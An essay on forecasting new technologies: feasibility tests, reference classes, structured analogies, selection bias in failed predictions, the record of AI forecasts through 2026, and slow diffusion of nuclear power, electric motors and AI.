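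Even people who accept the physics disagree about the timing. In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, Robin Hanson calls Drexler one of his heroes and agrees that physical law allows the full technology. But he objects that Drexler gives no argument for expecting it to arrive suddenly, beyond the fact that the finished factories would work fast. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years since 1986, which he took to mean one to three more centuries, though at a steady pace those percentages imply roughly 60 to 240 years. His main point is that a technology physics allows could still arrive at almost any speed, and this doesn't depend on his estimates.

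Official reviews left the matter open. According to Open Philanthropy, a US National Academy of Sciences report found no specific flaws in Drexler's calculations, but said that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speeds that such systems would achieve, and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, though it seems to have been considering the earlier assemblers. In an article for the Oxford Martin School, Drexler called the Academy's assessment favourable, which overstates its support because the report declined to endorse his numbers. He also said that the greatest obstacles were now institutional.

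Experiments have made some progress since then. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, sets out five milestones: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. He counts only the first as achieved. In 1990, IBM researchers spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms, and in 2003 a Japanese group used a microscope tip to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back, at 78 degrees above absolute zero. A 2008 study proposed a complete set of tools for building with diamond, but Rintamaki found no published experiment that directly followed it up. He supports the field and plans to run such experiments himself, which makes his judgement that only a handful of relevant ones exist somewhat more credible.

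Supporters blame the slow progress on a lack of money and interest, while Jones blames the difficulty of the science. Both could be true, but hardly anyone has tried, so there is too little evidence to tell the two explanations apart. This lack of evidence also makes the sixth test hard to apply. The technology requires no unknown discovery if finding enough reliable reactions is routine work, as Szabo assumed, but much of it does if Smalley was right about the chemistry.

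### Four technologies on six tests

At the end of March 1939, fission passed fewer of these tests than controlled fusion does now, yet bombs existed six years later, and there are still no fusion plants. The difference is that in 1939 a few physicists with borrowed equipment could answer the next open question within months, and most of the answers were encouraging. In fusion, answering the next question often requires a machine that costs billions and takes a decade or more to build. A low score on these tests is a good reason to withhold confidence, but it counts against feasibility only when people have looked for the evidence and failed to find it, as with cold fusion.

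| Test | Fission, end of March 1939 | Cold fusion | Controlled fusion, 2026 | Molecular manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing laws known | Mostly; the theory of fission was weeks old | Yes, and they predict no measurable effect | Yes, though plasma is hard to calculate | Yes, though many reactions are hard to predict |
| Existence proof | None known; Oklo was found in 1972 | Only fusion with muons, a different process | The Sun and the hydrogen bomb, neither much like a power plant | Living cells, which are soft and wet |
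| Independent replication | Yes, within weeks | No | Yes | Yes for moving single atoms; nothing larger to replicate |
| Decisive quantity against its threshold | Partly: more than one neutron per fission, but k unmeasured | Failed: some twenty million times too few neutrons for one watt | Passed for the fuel, not for a whole plant | No single quantity; reliability and range of reactions unmeasured |
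| Design with a margin for error | No | No | Partly: experimental reactors, but no proven plant | Partly: generous margins in some parts, "black boxes" in others |
| No step waits on an unknown discovery | Unclear until physicists had tested isotopes and moderators | Fails: needs a new kind of nuclear reaction | Probably passes; materials and tritium supply remain unproven | Disputed |

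## Choosing comparison cases and counting the failures

The six tests give no dates. Forecasters can instead look at what happened to similar projects to estimate how long a project will take and whether anyone will finish it, if they can say which projects are similar.

### Inside view and outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a course on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that he then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, what had happened to other teams at the same stage. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and the others had all taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team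 finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the textbook.

Fox knew the history of the other teams, but he had still given an optimistic estimate. He had used what Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky came to call the inside view, forecasting from the details of the case. The outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, called the reference class. The share of those cases with a given outcome is the base rate. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is known about the particular case. For example, the best first guess for the height of a woman in New York is the average for women in the city, but it should go up if her son plays centre for his school basketball team.

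Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that people tend to treat each decision as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Kahneman's team lost time to illnesses, divorces and trouble with officials. Each of these was too unlikely to plan for, but it was likely that something of the kind would happen. A project with 20 possible setbacks, each independent and 5% likely, has a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

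Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and doesn't count it as evidence for the outside view. He argues that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly what to expect. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 advice that planners should use reference classes alongside their traditional methods. The method suits routine construction, where there are plenty of finished projects to compare, but someone forecasting the effects of the first atomic bomb, or of AGI, doesn't have many comparable cases.

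### Cases from the same barrel

Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* is about people using the outside view where it doesn't apply. Plato argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must come from death. When his opponent, Phaecrinon, objects that sleep and death are different things, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view, like a software manager who insists that his project is special. Phaecrinon replies that textbook projects all face similar kinds of delay, but calling both sleep and death "cyclical processes" does not make them random draws from the same set. Plato could just as well have compared life to a candle, which does not relight after it burns out.

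Two people who take the outside view but choose different reference classes have no obvious way to settle their disagreement. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". One person might forecast the effects of the internet from agriculture and another from television. If they argued about how the internet works instead, they could at least test some of their claims.

Phaecrinon thinks the right method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate how a new machine will behave when they understand its parts, which is how they landed a spacecraft on the Moon without a record of earlier landings. When many people have done the same kind of task and usually underestimated it, their record predicts better than calculation. When something is both new and poorly understood, perhaps neither calculation nor past records work. Yudkowsky later suggested a rule for telling these situations apart.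 If the new case differs from the examples more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is making an analogy and should not call it an outside view.

The bomb project posed more than one kind of problem. Frisch and Peierls could not have learned the critical mass of uranium-235 from the record of earlier explosives, but they understood the physics well enough to calculate a rough answer. The separation plants, however, were a huge construction project, and an estimate based on other large, unfamiliar plants would probably have been higher than the cost Compton's committee expected.

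Defenders of the outside view usually reply that inside views fail more often than their holders realise. Plato ends the dialogue by saying that two people who discuss causes may agree on the same mistake, and that even a poor outside view might be more reliable. Defenders also cite psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which people who relied on their own detailed models of politics often did badly. The best forecasters also had to choose between many possible reference classes, and they still did well.

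One of these defenders gives an example from AI. People used to argue that AI had recently reached "insect-level intelligence", at about the time computers matched the processing power of an insect's brain, so AI should reach human-level intelligence when computers matched the processing power of a human brain. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had said much the same about machines of around 1990, and in 1998 Bostrom dated insect-level intelligence to the 1970s. Since experts had formed this impression repeatedly over decades, it was a weak basis for a forecast. This is a good use of the outside view because it compares several judgements of the same kind and does not depend on AI resembling any earlier technology.

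The tournament results don't show how far forecasting skill extends beyond the questions used. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to find out how quickly this success fades on other kinds of question.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objects to the term "outside view" itself, because people now use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, starting from a gut feeling about what is likely, and distrusting anything that sounds weird. The evidence in favour of the outside view comes mostly from reference classes, but people trust these other methods because they share the name. His impression is that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference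 class, and he wants people to name the method instead. Others reply that most of these methods are alike in relying on patterns in past cases without a causal model, and that anyone confused can ask which one a speaker means. Even so, naming the method is better, because once someone says "reference class", others can ask which cases are in it and why.

### An experiment with structured analogies

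People who forecast from an analogy often find one that supports their view and then stop looking. The US Environmental Protection Agency relied on the example of Milford Haven, in Wales, when it approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, use this example to argue for a more careful procedure, which has five steps:

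1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target case, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, scores each analogy's similarity out of 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
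5. The administrator derives a forecast using a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the outcome of the highest-scoring analogy.

One expert, asked about a hostile takeover bid for a telephone company, scored a bank takeover 8, a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of facilities 3. The bank takeover scored highest, so the forecast was that the bid would succeed at about the price offered.

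Green and Armstrong tried the method on eight real conflicts, disguising those that had already happened so that experts would not recognise them. The experts chose from a list of three to six outcomes for each conflict. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 0 | 8 |
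| Artists' sit-in at a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes' demand for 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's grievance over a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Appliance maker's deal with a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries' dispute over water | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

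Unaided experts forecast correctly 32% of the time, barely better than chance. Green's companion study of eight real conflicts, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, found that they were also little better than novices. Structured analogies raised average accuracy to 46% and improved forecasts for seven of the eight conflicts.

Experts who gave two or more analogies were right in 56% of their forecasts, compared with 38% for those who gave only one. When experts had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one, 60% of their forecasts were right. Neither years of experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the case with other people improved accuracy.

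Experts also did worse when they overruled their own analogies. In 22 cases they predicted something other than what their analogies implied. They were right in 25% of those cases, while the rule would have been right in 45%.

The 60% figure rests on only 23 forecasts. If they were independent, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random, and experts who can recall several relevant cases may know more about the subject. The choice of rule also mattered, because four ways of combining all the analogies were right only 39 or 40% of the time. Green and Armstrong had chosen their more successful rule before checking its accuracy, which makes the 46% more credible.

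The method may not work as well for new technologies. Strikes, takeovers and pay disputes happen all the time, the people in them have familiar motives, and some of the experts had taken part in similar ones. Nobody has direct experience of two or more technologies like AGI. The experts also chose from a short list of outcomes without dates, whereas anyone forecasting a new technology has to think of the possible outcomes and estimate when they might happen. Green and Armstrong say that the method is useful only when experts can think of analogies, and they call for research on more situations.

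Evidence from other fields was scarce and mixed when they wrote. A similar method for forecasting sales during promotions did no better than an expert buyer. But when researchers asked 123 people to estimate how long a computer assignment would take, those who first thought of similar tasks were twice as likely to finish within their estimate. A forecaster of new technology can at least copy the procedure by listing several cases and their differences before deciding what they imply.

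### The argument over famous failed predictions

Experts who said something was impossible shortly before it happened are a ready-made reference class for many people. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and Yudkowsky both use such cases to argue against trusting confident claims that a technology is far off. Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine, and Szilard thought of the chain reaction soon afterwards. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant about 10%, a few years before he built the first reactor. In 1908, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

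The researcher Michael Aird largely agrees with Ord and Yudkowsky about expert forecasts, but he thinks these cases are weaker evidence than they suggest. Ord wrote that Szilard had his idea "the very next morning", which makes the timing sound like an astonishing coincidence. But Rutherford's speech prompted the idea, and Ord acknowledges in a footnote that it may not have come the next day. Rutherford may also have been playing down atomic energy on purpose. An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so judging Fermi's accuracy would require more of his predictions. The only evidence for Wright's remark is his own memory of it seven years later. Even if he remembered it correctly, it was a private comment that he may not have meant as a forecast.

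Aird adds that the sample is very small and that Ord and Yudkowsky probably chose the cases because they fitted the argument. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has used the Fermi story for the same purpose. Aird suggests that the repeated use of such ambiguous stories may be weak evidence that clear ones are hard to find, though he did not search for others.

One critic replied that if Rutherford's dismissal provoked the discovery, technology looks even harder to predict, because he could hardly have expected his dismissal to have that effect. Aird accepted much of this. Another critic said that the phrase "remote possibility" misleads listeners even if the speaker privately means 10%. Fermi also thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, which suggests that most of the information needed to predict it was not yet available.

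A third critic pointed out that people can always find a reason not to count an old prediction as serious. Unless today's experts state their predictions more carefully, people could make the same excuses for them. This is a good warning against dismissing cases one by one, but it doesn't address how the cases were chosen.

Others defended the small sample by arguing that someone who has no idea what a jelly baby weighs can learn a lot by weighing just one. Aird agreed that small samples can be very informative, but only if they are representative. The jelly baby is useful because it is picked from the packet at random, and nobody chose the stories about Rutherford and Wright that way. These cases show that leading experts can be badly wrong when they say something is far off, which is enough to answer anyone who treats such a statement as proof, but they do not show how often experts make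 this mistake.

### How selection distorts a failure rate

Suppose that experts have made 1,000 confident statements that some technology would not arrive soon, and that a share f of them were wrong. People remember each wrong statement with probability a and each correct one with probability b. Among the statements that people remember, the share that were wrong is

f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b).

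Wrong statements make better stories, so a is much larger than b. The table below uses invented values of 20% for a and 0.1% for b, but the effect is similar whenever people are much more likely to remember failures.

| True failure rate | Failures remembered | Correct statements remembered | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 of 50 | about 1 of 950 | 91% |
| 20% | 40 of 200 | about 1 of 800 | 98% |
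| 50% | 100 of 500 | 0.5 of 500 on average | 99.5% |

Experts who were right 95% of the time look almost as unreliable as experts who were right half the time. Correcting the apparent rate would require the values of a and b, which nobody knows.

The number of examples doesn't help much either. If 50 statements were wrong and people remember each with a probability of 20%, the chance that they remember at least four is over 99%. With 500 wrong statements it is practically certain. Finding four failures by searching for them is therefore almost no evidence about which group of experts we are dealing with. Four wrong statements drawn at random would be much stronger evidence, because that would happen about once in 160,000 draws if the true failure rate were 5%, and once in 16 if it were 50%.

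People who expect too little of a new technology can make the same mistake by collecting predictions of flying cars and cheap fusion power.

Selected cases can still set a minimum for how often something happens. Kokotajlo suggested listing the 100 most important technological advances. If aircraft and nuclear weapons are on the list, and both took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of important advances were surprises of this kind. This is a better argument than a list of quotations because it fixes the total number of cases, though it still depends on who counts as surprised. Secrecy explains much of the public's surprise at the atomic bomb, and physicists who had read the reports of 1941 had good reason to expect one.

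### Records that include the ordinary cases

It is better to choose cases by a measurement unrelated to whether anyone made a foolish prediction. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in technological trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record that had been rising by two units a year rose by 40 at once, that would be a 20-year jump. In 2020, after studying 37 trends, AI Impacts reported ten events that had each clearly produced a jump of more than 100 years. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons, which suddenly raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive.

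Large jumps do happen, but the figures don't show how often new technologies produce them, because AI Impacts was looking for trends that might contain jumps. Kokotajlo thought the collection could be a less biased sample for studying expert surprise, though he conceded that a large jump is more likely than ordinary progress to have surprised people. Researchers would also have to find out what experts expected before each event, because the trend alone doesn't show that.

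Another approach is to score every prediction on an old list. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, published 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) discusses how they turned out, using a 2002 study by Richard Albright. Eight experts rated each prediction on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 45% passed. The best included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

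It is hard to say whether 45% is good, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same predictions. Some of the predictions, such as one that there would be new techniques for keeping fit, were also so vague that the panel disagreed about whether they had come true.

But Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the predictions. They also gave 25 "less likely" innovations even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which allows odds as high as 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have considered the main 100 more likely than that. He admits that their intentions are not always clear, since they also said they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

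Kahn and Wiener erred in the opposite direction from Rutherford, partly because of the form of their list. A list of innovations predicted to arrive can only be wrong when one does not arrive, and a list of things experts called impossible can only be wrong when one of them happens. Neither kind of list shows whether experts in general expect too much or too little.

### The record of AI forecasts

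A second review by Muehlhauser (2016) supports only part of the common claim that researchers have always promised human-level AI within a few decades and have always been wrong. Some early researchers were too optimistic. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would transform science by 1978, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation.

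Some of the most famous quotations are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. He denied saying it, and the article contained other obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In 1960 Herbert Simon did write that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, so he may not have meant human-level AI in the current sense.

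A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a more balanced picture. Only 27% expected AI at an adult human level within 20 years, while 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50.

Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, seems to have been mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. About 70% of the individual forecasts in one well-known collection also came from three groups of people, who may have influenced each other. The record of failed promises is therefore closer to one large failure than to dozens of independent ones, though it is still a good reason to distrust researchers who announce that human-level AI is close because early programs look impressive.

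More recent forecasts have been wrong in different directions. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their answers "just right" overall. A 2021 analysis of 64 forecasting questions about AI, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Gizmodo reported that AI experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

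A survey of forecasts for 2025 did better. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. On a test of cybersecurity skills, however, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

By October 2026, most AI forecasts from the previous year and a half had proved too slow. Todd (2026) scored several groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey,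 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Todd also checked his own forecasting. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He thinks he gave too little weight to evidence that progress had sped up after 2024. He also overlooked how quickly steady doubling can raise a score. A rise from 2% to 4% looks small, but four more doublings bring the score to 64%.

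Forecasters who expected very fast progress made the opposite error. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Revenue, however, grew faster than they had predicted.

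Todd's results are a strong reason to distrust forecasts that assumed AI would slow down in 2025 and 2026, but weaker evidence that forecasters will always underestimate progress. Most of the missed forecasts depended on the same fast trend, so they are not independent, and 18 months is a short period. The direction of error has also changed several times in ten years, so a rule such as "experts are too cautious" could easily fail next time.

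Overconfidence is a more consistent problem. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027. On one question about programming contests, readers could have answered "between 0 and 100%", but Carlini found that their ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half could be right, whatever happened.

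Todd and most of the other forecasters he scored expected no large change in economic output or employment by late 2026. There has been none, even though AI improved much faster than they had predicted.

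## Why a feasible technology may not have the expected effects

A technology changes an economy only through diffusion, its spread through firms, households and institutions, so the gap between AI's progress and its economic effects is not surprising. Laboratory results are a poor guide to most of the factors that affect diffusion. People have to be able to afford the technology. They often need other inventions to go with it, and have to reorganise their work before they benefit. Regulators have to permit it, and rivals may respond in ways that limit its use.

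Forecasts about nuclear energy had mixed success. Frisch and Peierls estimated the power of the atomic bomb fairly accurately five years before the first test. Officials who promised very cheap nuclear electricity were wrong, and so were the many people who expected countries to keep using the bomb in war.

### Electricity "too cheap to meter"

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children could expect electricity "too cheap to meter". The economic historian Paul David thought that no technology after nuclear power captured the public's imagination as deeply until computers (*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, 2000).

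The promise had some basis in physics. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 23 million kilowatt-hours of heat, and a power station can turn roughly a third of that into electricity. But customers also have to pay for the power station. As an invented but realistic example, suppose a reactor costs $6,000 to build for each kilowatt of capacity, and its owners pay 8% a year to finance it.

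- Financing: 8% of $6,000 = $480 a year
- Output at 90% of capacity: 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7,900 kilowatt-hours a year
- Construction cost per kilowatt-hour: about 6 cents

Nuclear fuel usually adds less than one cent, so free uranium would hardly change the bill. Staff, repairs and power lines cost extra.

Engineers in the 1950s could learn from a prototype reactor that it would drive a turbine and roughly how much steel and concrete it needed, but not what the fiftieth reactor would cost. Many products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, but American reactors became more expensive during the 1970s, partly because regulators tightened safety rules during construction. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, finished in 2024, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

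Countries with the same knowledge of physics also made very different choices about nuclear power. After the oil crisis of 1973, France built dozens of similar reactors, which now supply about two-thirds of its electricity. Italy closed all of its reactors after a referendum in 1987. Nuclear power supplies about 9% of the world's electricity today. Regulators can learn a good deal about a machine's hazards from early experiments, but they can't use those experiments to predict how much hazard voters will accept thirty years later.

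### How electric motors changed factories

The standard example of slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories, which *Computer And Dynamo* (David 1989) compares with the spread of computers. Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in the early 1880s, and a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883 (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). By 1929, electric motors had almost replaced steam (David and Wright 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). The table combines the figures from these histories.

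| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving machinery in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

In a factory in 1880, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole floor. Most early buyers of large electric motors replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts, belts and layout.

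Salesmen promoted electric motors as a way to save coal. By the 1890s some factories had given each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But Devine found that fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was about 0.1 to 0.75% of total cost. Someone in 1895 with perfect figures for coal use could reasonably have concluded that electric motors would never matter much to manufacturing.

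The larger gains came when manufacturers put a separate motor on each machine, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order the work required and run cranes through the space the shafts had filled. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafts, so buildings could be lighter. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who were often getting 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have chosen motors even if they had needed several times as much power.

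Engineers therefore knew about the main benefit by 1901, and by 1904 most observers expected individual motors to take over for nearly all large tools. The switch still took another two decades. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked well enough that replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity also stayed expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when larger power stations and regional networks brought down the price. The networks could grow partly because new laws freed electricity companies from regulation by individual towns. In the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good, firms built new plants around unit drive.

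Manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to labour and capital for about thirty years, but it then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Electricity is one candidate, but the labour market had also changed. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after inflation were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which encouraged firms to hire and organise workers differently. David and Wright think that electrification and these labour market changes reinforced each other, which would make motors only part of the explanation.

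David used this history to explain the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." By the late 1980s, he argued, computers had spread through the economy about as far as electric motors had spread through factories in 1900. A technology with many uses needs new equipment, skills, regulations and habits, and putting these in place usually takes "decades, rather than years". He also described enthusiasts as long-sighted, because they see the distant future clearly but miss the obstacles just ahead.

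American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, as he had hoped, but slowed again after about 2004. The comparison with motors therefore explained the delay better than it predicted how large or lasting the gain would be. It also relied on one country's experience of one technology, which is not enough to establish that the delay always lasts forty years.

### Weapons that nobody used again

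The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan within 24 days of the first test. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, which has surprised many well-informed people. C. P. Snow, who had been gloomy about uranium in 1939, told American scientists in 1960 that some of the world's nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years, through accident, folly or madness.

Weapons tests can show what a bomb does to a target, but not what a government will do once its enemy has bombs too. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, American leaders had to consider retaliation, and by the 1960s each side could destroy much of the other even after being attacked. As the bomb's effect became more certain, governments had more reason not to use it. It still had an enormous influence on strategy and diplomacy, so how often it was used in war is a poor measure of how much it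 mattered.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) places today's fears about AI in a long line of false alarms. He recounts that armies used poison gas heavily in the First World War, and that a British prime minister later warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Armies then made almost no use of gas in the Second World War. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. After the Cold War ended peacefully, people called terrorism an existential threat. Mueller thinks alarmists have now turned to AI because their earlier threats faded.

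He is right about forecasts of certain doom. Morgenthau moved from what the weapons could do to what governments would do as if there were no choices in between. But a disaster that did not happen is weak evidence that the risk was small. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war was the same every year from 1945 to 2026. The probability of getting through all 81 years is then

(1 − p)⁸¹,

where p is the annual risk. For p = 0.1% this is 92%, for p = 1% it is 44%, and for p = 5% it is under 2%. Eight decades of peace therefore count heavily against a risk of 5% a year, but they favour 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. Most people would consider a 1% annual risk of nuclear war very alarming.

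A record that counts only wars leaves out near misses, which are also informative. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm.

Alarm may also have helped prevent some of the disasters. Mueller approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial's claim that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to," but people rarely decide to restrain something that nobody has warned them about. Any such list is also biased, because nobody would be left to compile it if a warning about the end of civilisation had come true.

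Mueller jokes that if everyone survives, people who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at 10% will be able to claim they were 90% right. A single forecast of 10% is consistent with either outcome, as Fermi's was, so people have to judge it by the reasons behind it.

### AI as normal or abnormal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's largest effects will arrive over decades. They use "normal" to mean a tool that people can keep under control and that spreads through society much as earlier tools did. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They present this view as their median expectation and give no probabilities.

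Their argument depends on separating four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In invention, researchers develop new methods, such as large language models. A model's test scores are evidence about this stage only. In innovation, companies turn the methods into applications. Adoption is a person or firm's decision to use an application, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law: training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion.

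Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They studied about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A widely sold tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

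Many people can use AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved workers about a quarter of the time they spent using it.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied later in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, although the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Doctors began asking ChatGPT about treatment plans without needing a hospital committee to approve it first. One study the group cites found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in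 a year. Because a chatbot takes instructions in ordinary language, people can fit it into their work as they would a junior assistant, with little new equipment or training.

The group also argues that hours of use don't measure importance. Most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a disastrous policy idea from a single conversation with a chatbot. In the group's scenario, only AI companies, governments and armed forces matter much as users at first. AI companies would use AI to build better AI until it reached superintelligence. The superintelligence would then help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

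This is a good reply to the evidence about crime and sepsis software, which hardly resembles a chatbot, but it is less convincing about diffusion as a whole. One reader of the AI Futures Project pointed out that lots of people using chatbots is different from organisations handing real processes over to AI. He still has to sign documents in pen and fax them to people who have used email for four decades. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT is adding it to an otherwise unchanged way of working, as manufacturers did when they first adopted motors.

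Another rebuttal, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if so, that isn't evidence about whether AI will spread slowly.

### Bottlenecks in late 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), when they announced a research organisation to study how society adapts to AI. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change.

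Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many heads of AI companies, and some of their fiercest critics, score high on potential and low on obstacles. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions from disruption often show the reverse pattern. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

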